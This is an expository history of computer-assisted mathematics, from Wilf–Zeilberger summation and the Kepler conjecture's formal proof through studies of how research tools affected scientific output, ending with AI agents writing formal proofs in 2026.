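Many formulas in mathematics contain sums of binomial coefficients. The coefficient C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and adding it up over all k gives 2ⁿ. Proving a harder identity of this kind used to take a clever argument, often a different one each time. Around 1990 Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger found a routine that works for a large class of them:

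1. Divide by the expected answer, so that the claim becomes that some terms F(n, k) add up to 1. Here F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ.
2. Have a program look for a second function G with F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).
3. Add up both sides over all k. On the right, each G cancels against its neighbour and leaves zero, so the total for n + 1 is the same as for n.
4. Check that the total is 1 for n = 0.

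In this example, G is F multiplied by −k/(2(n + 1 − k)). A reader can reconstruct the whole proof from that fraction alone and check the fraction in a few lines of algebra, however long the program took to find it.

Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger (1997), in *A=B*, describe related programs for sums whose answer nobody has guessed. One program finds an equation linking the sum for n to earlier values, and another uses that equation either to find a simple formula of a specified type or to prove that none exists. The computer scientist Knuth, in *Don Knuth's Foreword to A=B*, describes trying this on a sum whose first values are 1, 8, 88 and 1,088. In a few minutes the program produced an equation that can be used to show that the sum has no simple form. Stenger (2015), in *A = B*, points to an article that uses these methods to solve 27 problems from the *American Mathematical Monthly* that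 readers were expected to solve by ingenuity.

For a single identity, this usually just saves time, since people had proved many of them by hand. Proofs that no simple formula exists are harder to imagine without a program. Knuth expected people to "leap into new territory" once the old problems had become routine, and specialists did find harder problems. They extended the methods to integrals and to sums over several variables, and Carsten Schneider developed summation software that physicists use on Feynman diagrams. In 2011, Christoph Koutschan, Manuel Kauers and Zeilberger used the same approach to prove a conjecture from the 1980s about counting symmetrical stacks of cubes.

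### Simon and Newell's forecast

These programs each did one narrow task, whereas Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had forecast in 1958 that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected a computer to become world chess champion in that time, but none beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. No program had done so by 1968. The four-colour theorem was important, but its proof was planned by Appel and Haken rather than by a program. A better candidate is the Robbins problem, which a program solved in 1996, 28 years after the deadline.

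Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the rules allow the parts of a sum to change places and brackets to move. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + means "or" and n means "not", the rule holds. When x is true, both inner sums are true, so n makes both false, and the outer n makes the result true. When x is false, exactly one inner sum is true, so the whole expression is false. The hard part was showing that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from the three rules. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on this problem and gave it to students, but neither he nor they solved it.

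Steve Winker later proved that it would be enough to find two elements c and d for which c + d = c. William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, gave the problem to a program called EQP, which combined known equations to get new ones, simplified them, and discarded those that were too long, repeating this until it found a proof. The successful run took about eight days. The proof had only about a dozen steps, so people could check it by hand, and others soon rewrote it more readably.

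The proof is so short that a person might have found it with luck. But people had tried for sixty years, and they could not have judged from the intermediate equations whether they were getting closer, so the program probably enabled the discovery. It is more doubtful that the program fulfilled the forecast, because people had supplied the theorem it proved and few mathematicians outside the subject needed the answer.

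Even on a generous reading, Simon and Newell's ten-year prediction took 38 years to come true. The estimate of 200 programmer-years for Delaunay's theory, also made in 1958, was far too pessimistic. The astronomers already had a procedure to program, but Simon and Newell's prediction depended on someone inventing one.

### Pythagorean triples in two colours

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that it is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

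They used SAT solvers, the kind of program that later rechecked Lam's search. For this problem a typical solver works roughly as follows:

1. It guesses colours for a few numbers, say red for 7 and 24, and blue for 15 and 20.
2. It works out what follows. Since 7² + 24² = 25², the number 25 has to be blue. But 15² + 20² = 25² too, so 25 also has to be red.
3. It records that these four guesses can never occur together, and adds this to its list of conditions.
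4. It goes back, changes a guess and continues, until it has either coloured every number or shown that no choice of colours works.

The recorded conditions make the search possible, because each one rules out a huge number of colourings at once. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues also divided the problem into about a million smaller ones by fixing the colours of certain numbers, chosen because their colours would determine many others. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

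Anyone with a computer can check the colouring up to 7,824 in moments. The proof that none exists up to 7,825 filled almost 200 terabytes, but the group extracted a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild it. A separate program confirmed that no step in the proof could have ruled out the last valid colouring, if one existed, and that the proof ended in a contradiction. In 2017 another group confirmed the result using a checking program proved correct in Coq.

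The computer clearly made this result possible, but the proof doesn't explain why the colouring fails at 7,825. Some results with huge computer proofs can also be proved without a computer. Paul Erdős had conjectured that, for any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s and any limit, adding up the terms at some regular spacing takes the total past that limit, above or below zero. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to prove this for a limit of 2, with a proof of about 13 gigabytes. The next year Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture without relying on a computer.

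### Precise questions and cheap checks

In all these cases, researchers gave the computer a precise question, such as whether four fifth powers can add up to another fifth power or whether one equation follows from three others. Formulating that question was often a large part of the work. Ingham had turned Pólya's conjecture into a sum of waves sixteen years before Haselgrove used the idea, and EQP only had to find c and d because Winker had shown that they were enough for the proof.

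Checking an answer was also much easier than finding it. Even the proof about Pythagorean triples, which no one could read, consists of small steps that a simple program can test. Researchers could therefore safely use methods that weren't guaranteed to succeed, such as Plouffe's guesses or the lattice algorithm, because checking would soon reveal a wrong answer.

A search that finds nothing shows much less, unless it covers every case, as Lam's did. Before the Mertens conjecture was disproved, mathematicians had calculated M(x) for every x up to 7.8 billion without finding an exception.

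## 1998–2022: the Kepler conjecture and formal proof

Balls can fill space in infinitely many arrangements, so a computer cannot find the densest one by trying them all. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote that the pyramid used for stacking cannonballs packs them as tightly as possible. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 by reducing the problem to a long but finite list of calculations. Twelve referees could not finish checking their proof, so Hales organized a formal proof, which took until 2014.

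### Fejes Tóth's plan

In the cannonball packing, the centres of the balls lie at the corners and the face centres of a grid of cubes. If the balls have radius 1, each cube has sides of length 2√2 and contains pieces of balls that add up to four whole ones. The density, or share of space filled, is therefore

4 × (4π/3) / (2√2)³ = π/√18 ≈ 0.7405

Shifting the layers of balls gives infinitely many other packings with the same density. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1831 that no packing whose centres form a lattice is denser, but irregular packings were much harder to rule out. In 1958 C. A. Rogers proved that no packing can have a density above about 0.78. Scientific American quotes his remark that many mathematicians believe, and "all physicists know", that the limit is 0.7404.

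One natural approach is to give each ball the region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. For balls of radius 1, each region in the cannonball packing has a volume of √32, or about 5.66, and the ball fills 4.19 of it. Showing that no region in any packing could be smaller would prove Kepler right, but twelve balls can surround another so that its region is a regular dodecahedron with a volume of only 5.55. Regular dodecahedra don't fit together without gaps, so some regions nearby have to be larger.

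In 1953 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proposed averaging each region with its neighbours, up to 13 regions in all, and showed that Kepler's conjecture would follow if a certain weighted average was never below √32. The problem had a finite number of variables, and in 1964 he suggested using computers for it. Hales (1998), in *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*, points out that this plan could have failed even if Kepler was right, because some local arrangement might have had a lower average without being part of a denser packing. Nobody knew that the problem could be made finite in this way until the proof was complete.

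### Scores, maps and linear programs

Hales tried several ways of dividing up space before he and Ferguson settled on one. They gave each ball a score that depends only on balls whose centres are within a distance of 4. Apart from corrections that almost cancel over a large region, the score is related to the space around a ball by

space per ball = 5.810 − score/2.884

In the cannonball packing, eight regular tetrahedra meet at the centre of each ball, and each adds 0.0554 to the score. The total is 0.443, which gives a space of 5.657, or √32. Hales and Ferguson therefore had to prove that no arrangement scores more than 0.443. Hales, in *A Computer Verification of the Kepler Conjecture*, outlines the argument:

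1. Suppose that some arrangement scores more. Draw a map of the balls close to the central one, with a dot for each ball and lines between neighbours.
2. Prove that the map must satisfy a long list of conditions, and have a computer list every map that does. There were about 5,000.
3. Show, one map at a time, that no real arrangement with that map can have such a high score.

For most maps, Hales and Ferguson did the last step with linear programs, which test whether a set of simple inequalities can all hold at once. The true conditions involve complicated formulas for angles and volumes, so they replaced these formulas with new variables. For example, suppose x ≥ 2 and x + x² ≤ 3. If we write y for x² and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4, the conditions become x ≥ 2, y ≥ 4 and x + y ≤ 3. These cannot all hold, so the original conditions can't either. The proof used nearly 100,000 linear programs,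 each typically with 100 to 200 variables and 1,000 to 2,000 inequalities. When one program was not enough to rule out a map, they split the problem into smaller cases.

A few maps needed separate arguments. Ferguson's doctoral thesis dealt with the hardest one, which represents an arrangement with one ball at each pole and two rings of five between them.

### Interval arithmetic

The proof also depended on many inequalities about tetrahedra, typically with six variables, one for each edge length. Ordinary computer arithmetic could not prove these inequalities, because a computer can't test every possible length and it rounds its results. The proof therefore used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that certainly contains it, such as [3.14, 3.15] for π. The computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

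Suppose we want to prove that x² − x is below 2.6 whenever x is between 1 and 2:

x in [1, 2]: x² − x is in [1 − 2, 4 − 1] = [−1, 3]
x in [1, 1.5]: it is in [−0.5, 1.25]; x in [1.5, 2]: it is in [0.25, 2.5]

The range in the first line goes up to 3, although the true maximum is 2, so it proves nothing. Splitting the range of x in half gives the proof. With six variables, however, halving every range produces 64 boxes, and halving again produces 4,096. Hales and Ferguson needed less splitting because they also calculated how fast each function changes. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.11, 1.22], which doesn't settle whether the function is always positive. Using its rate of change gives [0.108, 0.927], which shows that it is, without any splitting.

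Hales learned about interval arithmetic in 1993, and it was a major reason he decided to work on the conjecture full-time from January 1994. He and Ferguson wrote separate programs in different languages to check each other's results. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), the calculations took about 2,000 hours on workstations of the time.

Computed solutions of the equations from Lorenz's 1963 experiment wind around a butterfly-shaped structure, the Lorenz attractor, but small errors grow so fast that an ordinary simulation can't show that the exact solutions do the same. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale included this question in a list of problems for the next century, and Warwick Tucker soon solved it using interval arithmetic.

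In *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, Tucker (2002) cut through the attractor with a plane and covered part of the plane with small rectangles. For each rectangle, the program calculated boxes that were certain to contain every solution starting there, and split them when they grew too large. It continued until the solutions returned to the plane, which they always did inside the area covered by rectangles, so they can never escape. The program also showed that neighbouring solutions eventually move apart fast enough for the motion to be chaotic.

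Some solutions slow down near the point where all three variables are zero and never return, so no program could follow them to the end. Tucker stopped the computation in a small cube around this point and worked out the motion there by hand, which took up more than half of his thesis. He also found and fixed some bugs in the programs. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Immler (2018) later confirmed the computed part with a program proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, but did not formalize Tucker's hand analysis.

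### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the subject, invited Hales to submit his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which had 250 pages of text and more than three gigabytes of code and data. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that twelve referees began work in 1999, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. After four years, Gábor reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it completely. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said that everything they had checked was as Hales described, but "it was too hard to look at the whole thing." Ian Stewart compared Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

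The *Annals* published the theoretical part in 2005, and a more specialized journal published the full proof, including the computer part, in 2006. The *Annals* also changed its policy so that referees would no longer have to check programs line by line, but would look at what the authors had done to prevent errors. The editors would treat such computations more like experiments and encourage others to reprove the results by different methods. This approach is close to Tymoczko's view of the four-colour theorem.

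### The Flyspeck project

In January 2003, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, which contains the initials of "formal proof of Kepler", and estimated that it would take 20 person-years. The project finished in August 2014. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) again puts the labour at about 20 years. Both figures are rough, but this forecast was much more accurate than the two 1958 forecasts for Delaunay's theory and for a theorem discovered by computer.

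The final account has twenty-two authors, and most of the work took place in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. They could divide the work easily because a proof assistant checks each lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof), no matter who wrote it. They used HOL Light for most of the project and Isabelle for the list of maps.

Hales spent much of his own time rewriting the mathematics. As he made the 1998 argument precise enough to formalize, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up space. It required more cases and longer computations, but it helped Hales shorten the text to about 300 pages.

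| Part of the formal proof | Size | Computer time |
|---|---|---|
| Text | About 300 pages | About 5 hours |
| List of maps | 18,762 maps | A few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 | About 15 hours |
| Inequalities | More than 23,000, after splitting | About 5,000 processor-hours |

The inequalities took so long because HOL Light has to prove the result of every addition and multiplication. An ordinary program checked them in only about 10 hours. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the formal check on other machines in 9,370 processor-hours and got identical results.

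The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in a central step of the 1998 proof, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) repaired it. The team also found a bug in the program that listed the maps. By luck it had not affected the original list, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two maps. None of these errors made the theorem false. Hales and colleagues caution that the 1998 proof and its programs may still contain errors, because the team checked the rewritten proof instead.

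As with Gonthier's proof, readers still have to trust the proof assistant and check the statement of the theorem. The core of HOL Light is only a few hundred lines long, and many experts have examined it. The formal statement says that the number of centres within a distance r of a fixed point is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

where c is a constant that may depend on the packing. The first term corresponds to a density of π/√18. The second allows for balls near the boundary, and matters less and less as r grows. Hales considers the weakest link to be one statement about the list of maps, which the team translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL Light.

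### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

Two years after Flyspeck ended, Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem in eight dimensions with a proof that other experts understood within days. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (Viazovska, 2016) proves that the densest packing has its centres on a lattice called E₈. This lattice contains every point whose eight coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers. The packing fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

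Viazovska used a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It needs a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves. They must satisfy three conditions:

- f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive.
- f is never positive at a distance of r or more from the centre.
- f̂ is never negative.

Now take a lattice packing of balls with radius r/2, and let V be the volume of space per ball. A standard formula says that adding up f over the lattice gives the same total as adding up f̂ over a related lattice and dividing by V. So

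f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y) ≥ f̂(0)/V

The first step holds because different centres are at least r apart, so every term except f(0) is zero or negative. The last step drops terms that are zero or positive. Since f(0) = f̂(0), V must be at least 1, and the density is at most the volume of one ball of radius r/2. A similar argument covers packings that are not lattices. The hard part is finding a function that makes r as small as possible.

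Cohn and Elkies searched for good functions by computer. Cohn (2016), in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*, gives the limits from later, more precise calculations:

| Dimension | Densest known packing | Upper limit from the method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.740480489 | 0.779746762 |
| 4 | 0.616850275 | 0.647704966 |
| 8 | 0.253669507 | 0.253669508 |
| 9 | 0.145774875 | 0.194555339 |
| 24 | 0.0019295743 | 0.0019295744 |

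In dimensions 8 and 24, the two columns agree except for rounding in the last digit. In *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, Cohn and Elkies gave a limit for dimension 8 that was too high by a factor of 1.000001. They conjectured that a perfect function existed in both dimensions, partly because a similar method had given the exact maximum number of balls that can touch another ball in those dimensions.

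The limit in the inequality above is exact only if all the dropped terms are zero, so f and f̂ must be zero at every distance between points of E₈, namely √2, √4, √6 and so on. By 2016 researchers could calculate the function to fifty decimal places, and they had guessed two of its coefficients exactly, as −27/10 and −3/2. But they had no formula for the function and no proof that it existed. Viazovska built it from modular forms, highly symmetrical functions that number theorists study. Many people had suspected that modular forms would help, but nobody had seen how to connect them to the problem. Within a week of publishing, Viazovska and four colleagues, including Cohn, had adapted the proof to 24 dimensions.

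The computer calculations gave mathematicians a definite target and strong evidence that it could be reached. Reaching it took another thirteen years, and Viazovska's idea did not come from the calculations. The new method does not replace Hales's proof, since its best limit in three dimensions is 0.7797. *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (2024) described a solution in four dimensions as "far out of reach".

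### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, a German Fields medalist, turned to formal proof because he was not quite sure of one of his own proofs, whereas Hales had done so because the referees had given up. Scholze and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding part of mathematical analysis so that methods from algebra would work in it, and they relied on a difficult theorem about what they call liquid vector spaces. In December 2020 Scholze publicly asked for help checking the theorem. He thought it might be his most important, but that nobody else had gone through all the details of the proof.

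Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who wrote the proof in Lean. They finished the part that worried Scholze most by June 2021 and the whole theorem in July 2022. The argument was correct apart from minor imprecisions.

Scholze also learned why the proof had to move from the real numbers to a more complicated number system. The volunteers needed some facts about convex shapes, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the shape. While discussing these facts with them, Scholze realized that the move turned a problem about non-convex shapes into one about convex shapes and whole numbers. For example, the set of points where √|x| + √|y| is at most 1 is not convex. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not the point halfway between them, where the sum is about 1.41. Commelin also found a simpler replacement for some of the machinery in the proof.

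The people using Lean came up with these ideas themselves, because they were working through every step of a proof that no one had read so closely before. A very patient reader with pen and paper might have had the same ideas.

### New theorems and the cost of a page

Up to 2022, mathematicians used proof assistants mainly to verify theorems that people had already proved, as in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the Liquid Tensor Experiment and Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem. Even after 2022, the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Math Scholar, said that the fastest way to get a formal proof was to find a human proof first.

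Flyspeck led indirectly to some new results. Hales's rewritten proof relies on an inequality that he found while simplifying the mathematics, not by running a proof assistant. It concerns balls of radius 1 packed around a central ball of the same size. A ball that touches the central one counts as 1, a ball whose centre is 2.52 or more from the central ball's centre counts as 0, and the value decreases linearly with distance in between. The total is never more than 12. This strengthens the older theorem that at most twelve balls can touch another of the same size, and Hales used it to prove two other conjectures about packings.

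Formal proof made a narrower contribution to the Kepler conjecture. It let mathematicians be certain of a theorem that was already known, after twelve experts had tried for years to verify the proof by reading it and failed.

This certainty took twenty person-years of work on 300 pages. Each page required an average of about 130 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work, and about 1,700 lines of code. Formalizing the text alone would have taken less time, because the twenty years also include verifying the computer calculations and formalizing much basic geometry. The whole formal proof probably took more than twice as much labour as the original proof. Hales worked on the original for a little over four and a half years after January 1994, and Ferguson for less, so together they spent at most about nine person-years, not counting Hales's earlier attempts.

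Later projects could reuse more of other people's work. In an interview, Tao credited shared libraries, especially Lean's mathlib, with making formal proof practical, since they already contain most of the basic theorems a new proof needs. But he also called the process "so painful". Few mathematicians had their own work formally checked until AI agents began to write formal proofs.

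## 2008–2025: measuring what research tools did to scientific output

The story of the Kepler conjecture shows what proof assistants did for one determined team. To learn what a tool does for ordinary researchers who have access to it, economists and other social scientists have compared the publications of thousands of researchers with and without a particular tool. They have done this for a computer network, a cheap motion sensor, supercomputers and AI. None of these studies measures the effects of computer algebra or proof assistants, so they apply to the earlier cases only by analogy.

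### BITNET

BITNET was an early network that let academics exchange email and data files. The City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981, and 225 institutions had joined by 1990. In *Restructuring Research* (2006), Agrawal and Goldfarb asked whether BITNET led researchers at different universities to write more papers together. For every pair of 270 American universities, they recorded whether the two had published a joint paper in any of seven electrical engineering journals in each year from 1981 to 1991.

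A simple comparison would exaggerate BITNET's effect on collaboration, because the leading research universities joined early and already collaborated more than most. Pairs of universities that were both on BITNET had a joint paper in about 0.32% of years, more than four times the 0.07% for other pairs. Agrawal and Goldfarb instead used difference-in-differences. They measured how much a pair's collaboration changed after both universities had joined, and subtracted the change over the same years among pairs that were not both connected. This left an increase of about 40%.

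Collaboration between two universities did not rise until both had joined the network, which makes it more likely that the network was responsible. The gain was largest, at 133%, between top-ranked and middle-ranked universities, especially neighbours such as MIT and Northeastern University. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers with expensive equipment could now send their data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis.

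The study could not show whether researchers produced more in total. The seven journals published roughly the same number of papers throughout, so joint papers mostly took the place of others.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, counted each scientist's papers instead. They followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions and compared those whose university had joined BITNET with those whose had not, adjusting for field, experience and earlier publications. On average, access made no significant difference to the number of papers, but output rose by 13% for women, by about 16% for scientists who had finished their doctorates 9 to 14 years earlier, and by 17% at universities ranked between 26th and 50th. Women may have gained more because they were less free to move or travel,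 and scientists at middle-ranked universities because they had fewer colleagues nearby.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Winkler, Levin and colleagues, 2010), a revised version by the same four researchers a year later, used a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists and found that BITNET did raise output on average. The average effect evidently depends on choices about the sample or the method. The larger gains for women and for scientists outside the elite universities appear in both versions and are probably more reliable. Both versions rely on the date a university joined BITNET, which does not show whether a particular scientist used it.

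Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that after universities joined BITNET, inventors connected to them patented substantially more, mostly in new teams. Patents with little connection to science did not increase, and neither did patents by company inventors without university ties. If a local economic boom had caused the rise, these patents would probably have risen too.

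### Kinect

Kinect automated part of researchers' work, whereas BITNET had helped them communicate. Microsoft launched it in November 2010 as a $150 motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Engineers who wanted computers to follow movement had been using ordinary cameras, or depth cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000, and writing their own software to work out where things were and how they moved. Kinect did much of this automatically. Within a week of the launch, a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, had written software that let other devices read its data. Microsoft had opposed such efforts but soon relented.

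Researchers could not have planned for Kinect's launch, so a change in their work just afterward was probably due to Kinect. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that Kinect changed who worked together. Teams needed motion-sensing specialists less, and specialists from other fields joined in through colleagues with broad knowledge.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, measured the effect on output using computer science and electrical engineering papers from 2007 to 2014. They matched each group of researchers with others who had published at a similar rate and with a similar number of co-authors before the launch.

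| Papers per person per year | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already working on motion sensing | 1.182 | 1.249 | +0.067 |
| Matched researchers | 1.214 | 1.153 | −0.061 |
| Took up motion sensing after the launch | 1.068 | 1.676 | +0.608 |
| Matched researchers | 1.086 | 1.022 | −0.064 |

For people already in the field, the difference between the two changes is 0.128 papers a year, or about 11% of their earlier output. Adjusting for each researcher's usual output and career stage lowers the estimate to 9%. These researchers also spread their work over about 8% more topics.

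The corresponding estimate for newcomers is 65%, but this is a poor guide to Kinect's effect because newcomers chose to take up a new subject and may have been entering a productive period anyway. Someone who publishes a lot also has more chances to publish something on motion sensing. The newcomers' papers on other subjects rose by 36%. Furman and Teodoridis see this as a wider benefit of the tool, but it would also happen if the group was simply more productive. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of automation from the effects of Kinect's low price and publicity.

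Stephen Watt used REDUCE to cut a three-month calculation to a weekend, a far larger gain than the 9% measured for the Kinect. He was timing a single task that suited the program, whereas the Kinect figure is an average over everything that thousands of people published. If writing motion-sensing software takes up a tenth of someone's working time, a tool that does all of it instantly will raise that person's output by only 11%.

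Counting papers also misses most of what a tool makes possible. Lander and Parkin's two-sentence note on fifth powers and the article in which Zabusky and Kruskal introduced solitons each count as one paper.

### Supercomputers and AI

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, tried to measure importance as well as quantity. They searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for AI terms and for acknowledgements thanking a supercomputing centre. They found about 5.2 million papers on or using AI, 228,000 that had used a supercomputer, and 25,000 in both groups. They counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top 1% for its field and year, and as novel if it introduced a word or phrase that at least five later papers used within five years.

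In biochemistry and related fields, 5% of papers that combined AI with supercomputing were in the top 1% by citations, five times the share expected by chance. Among highly cited papers, about 16% of those that combined the two were novel, compared with 5% of those that used neither. Papers that used only one were slightly more likely to be novel than those that used neither. These estimates control for the authors' earlier citations and the standing of their institutions and journals.

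Bianchini and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and that more able researchers and richer institutions may have adopted the technology first. The measure of novelty may also favour computational work, because people who invent a method usually name it, whether or not it leads to a discovery. In checks at two universities, the search of acknowledgements missed 30% and 38% of the papers that had used a supercomputer.

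Hao, Xu and colleagues studied six natural sciences, including physics, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They excluded mathematics and computer science because researchers in those fields develop AI methods as well as use them. A language model identified 310,957 of 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 (0.75%) as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

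Some of this gap could arise even if AI had no effect. Suppose 1% of papers use AI, whoever writes them, and one such paper is enough to make someone an AI user. A scientist with thirty papers then has a 26% chance of being a user, and a scientist with three papers has a 3% chance. Hao and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so early success is less likely to explain it, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The threefold gap is so much larger than the 9% for Kinect that much of it probably reflects who chose to use AI.

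Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics. A program turned each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its furthest point. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

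The study's conclusion that AI is narrowing science as a whole goes further than its evidence. AI papers cover a smaller range of topics than other papers, but fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI over the whole period, so the total range may have hardly changed. Not every research tool narrows research, either. Kinect users already in the field broadened their work, perhaps because Kinect produced new data, whereas many AI methods need a large collection of data to begin with.

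AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, allows a cleaner comparison because its results arrived suddenly. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures that would otherwise have required slow and costly experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that experimenters kept determining structures at almost the same rate, apparently with help from the predictions. Basic research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Some of that increase may come from researchers switching to the first group from the second, so it does not show how much research grew overall. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had turned to the newly described proteins.

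### The fall in research productivity

It is much harder to measure the effect of computers in general this way, because almost every researcher now has one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, instead looked at how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They start from the equation

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

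Their best-known example is the computer chip. For decades, the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this definition each researcher is less than one-eighteenth as productive. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports a fall of about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in medicine and agriculture. Computing became vastly cheaper over the same decades.

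The size of the fall depends on what counts as constant productivity. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first did. If that takes 18 times as many people, each adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher did in the early 1970s. Percentage growth is still a reasonable measure for economists, who want to know what keeps an economy growing at a steady rate. But by that measure, productivity falls whenever the same percentage gain takes more people, however large the gain is in absolute terms.

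Research productivity could have declined on the economists' measure even if computers helped. Suppose better computers made each chip researcher five times as productive. Without them, productivity would have fallen to one-ninetieth of its original level instead of one-eighteenth. If computers made no difference, it would have fallen to one-eighteenth without them too. The published figures fit both possibilities equally well because no group of chip makers went without computers for fifty years to provide a comparison.

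Other evidence makes it very unlikely that design software had no effect. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for engineers to lay out by hand or to check that they work together. Without the software, transistor counts would probably have stopped doubling long ago, however many people the industry hired.

The figures show that research productivity fell in these industries even as computing got cheaper. Growth continued because firms and governments kept adding researchers, as Bloom and colleagues explain. It is less clear whether the same is true of mathematics and theoretical physics, where no measure of progress is as simple as chip density.

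## 2023–2026: AI systems compared with the earlier tools

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems played a large part in solving two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in weeks they wrote formal proofs that would have taken human teams decades. These results are too recent to appear in studies of scientific output, but we can compare each one with what the older tools did.

Most of these systems use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), they became good at mathematics because developers now train them on problems whose answers a program can check, and let them compute for much longer on each question. Developers also run many copies together as agents, which carry out long tasks, use other software and check one another's work. Three years earlier, a model asked for the seventh decimal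 digit of 23/145 would have guessed. A current one passes the division to an ordinary program and gets 6. AI systems therefore depend on some of the older tools, especially Lean.

### Formal proofs in days

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a formal proof in Lean, with several years of funding. By early September 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude model had completed such a proof in eleven days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents worked under one researcher.

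In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and every finite group is built from simple ones, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by its staff completed the formal proof in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

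| Formal proof | Finished | Who wrote it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | Hales and 21 others | 11½ years |
| Scholze's theorem on liquid vector spaces | 2022 | Commelin and volunteers | 19 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | Dozens of agents and one researcher | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 2026 | Dozens of agents and Axiom's staff | 24 days |

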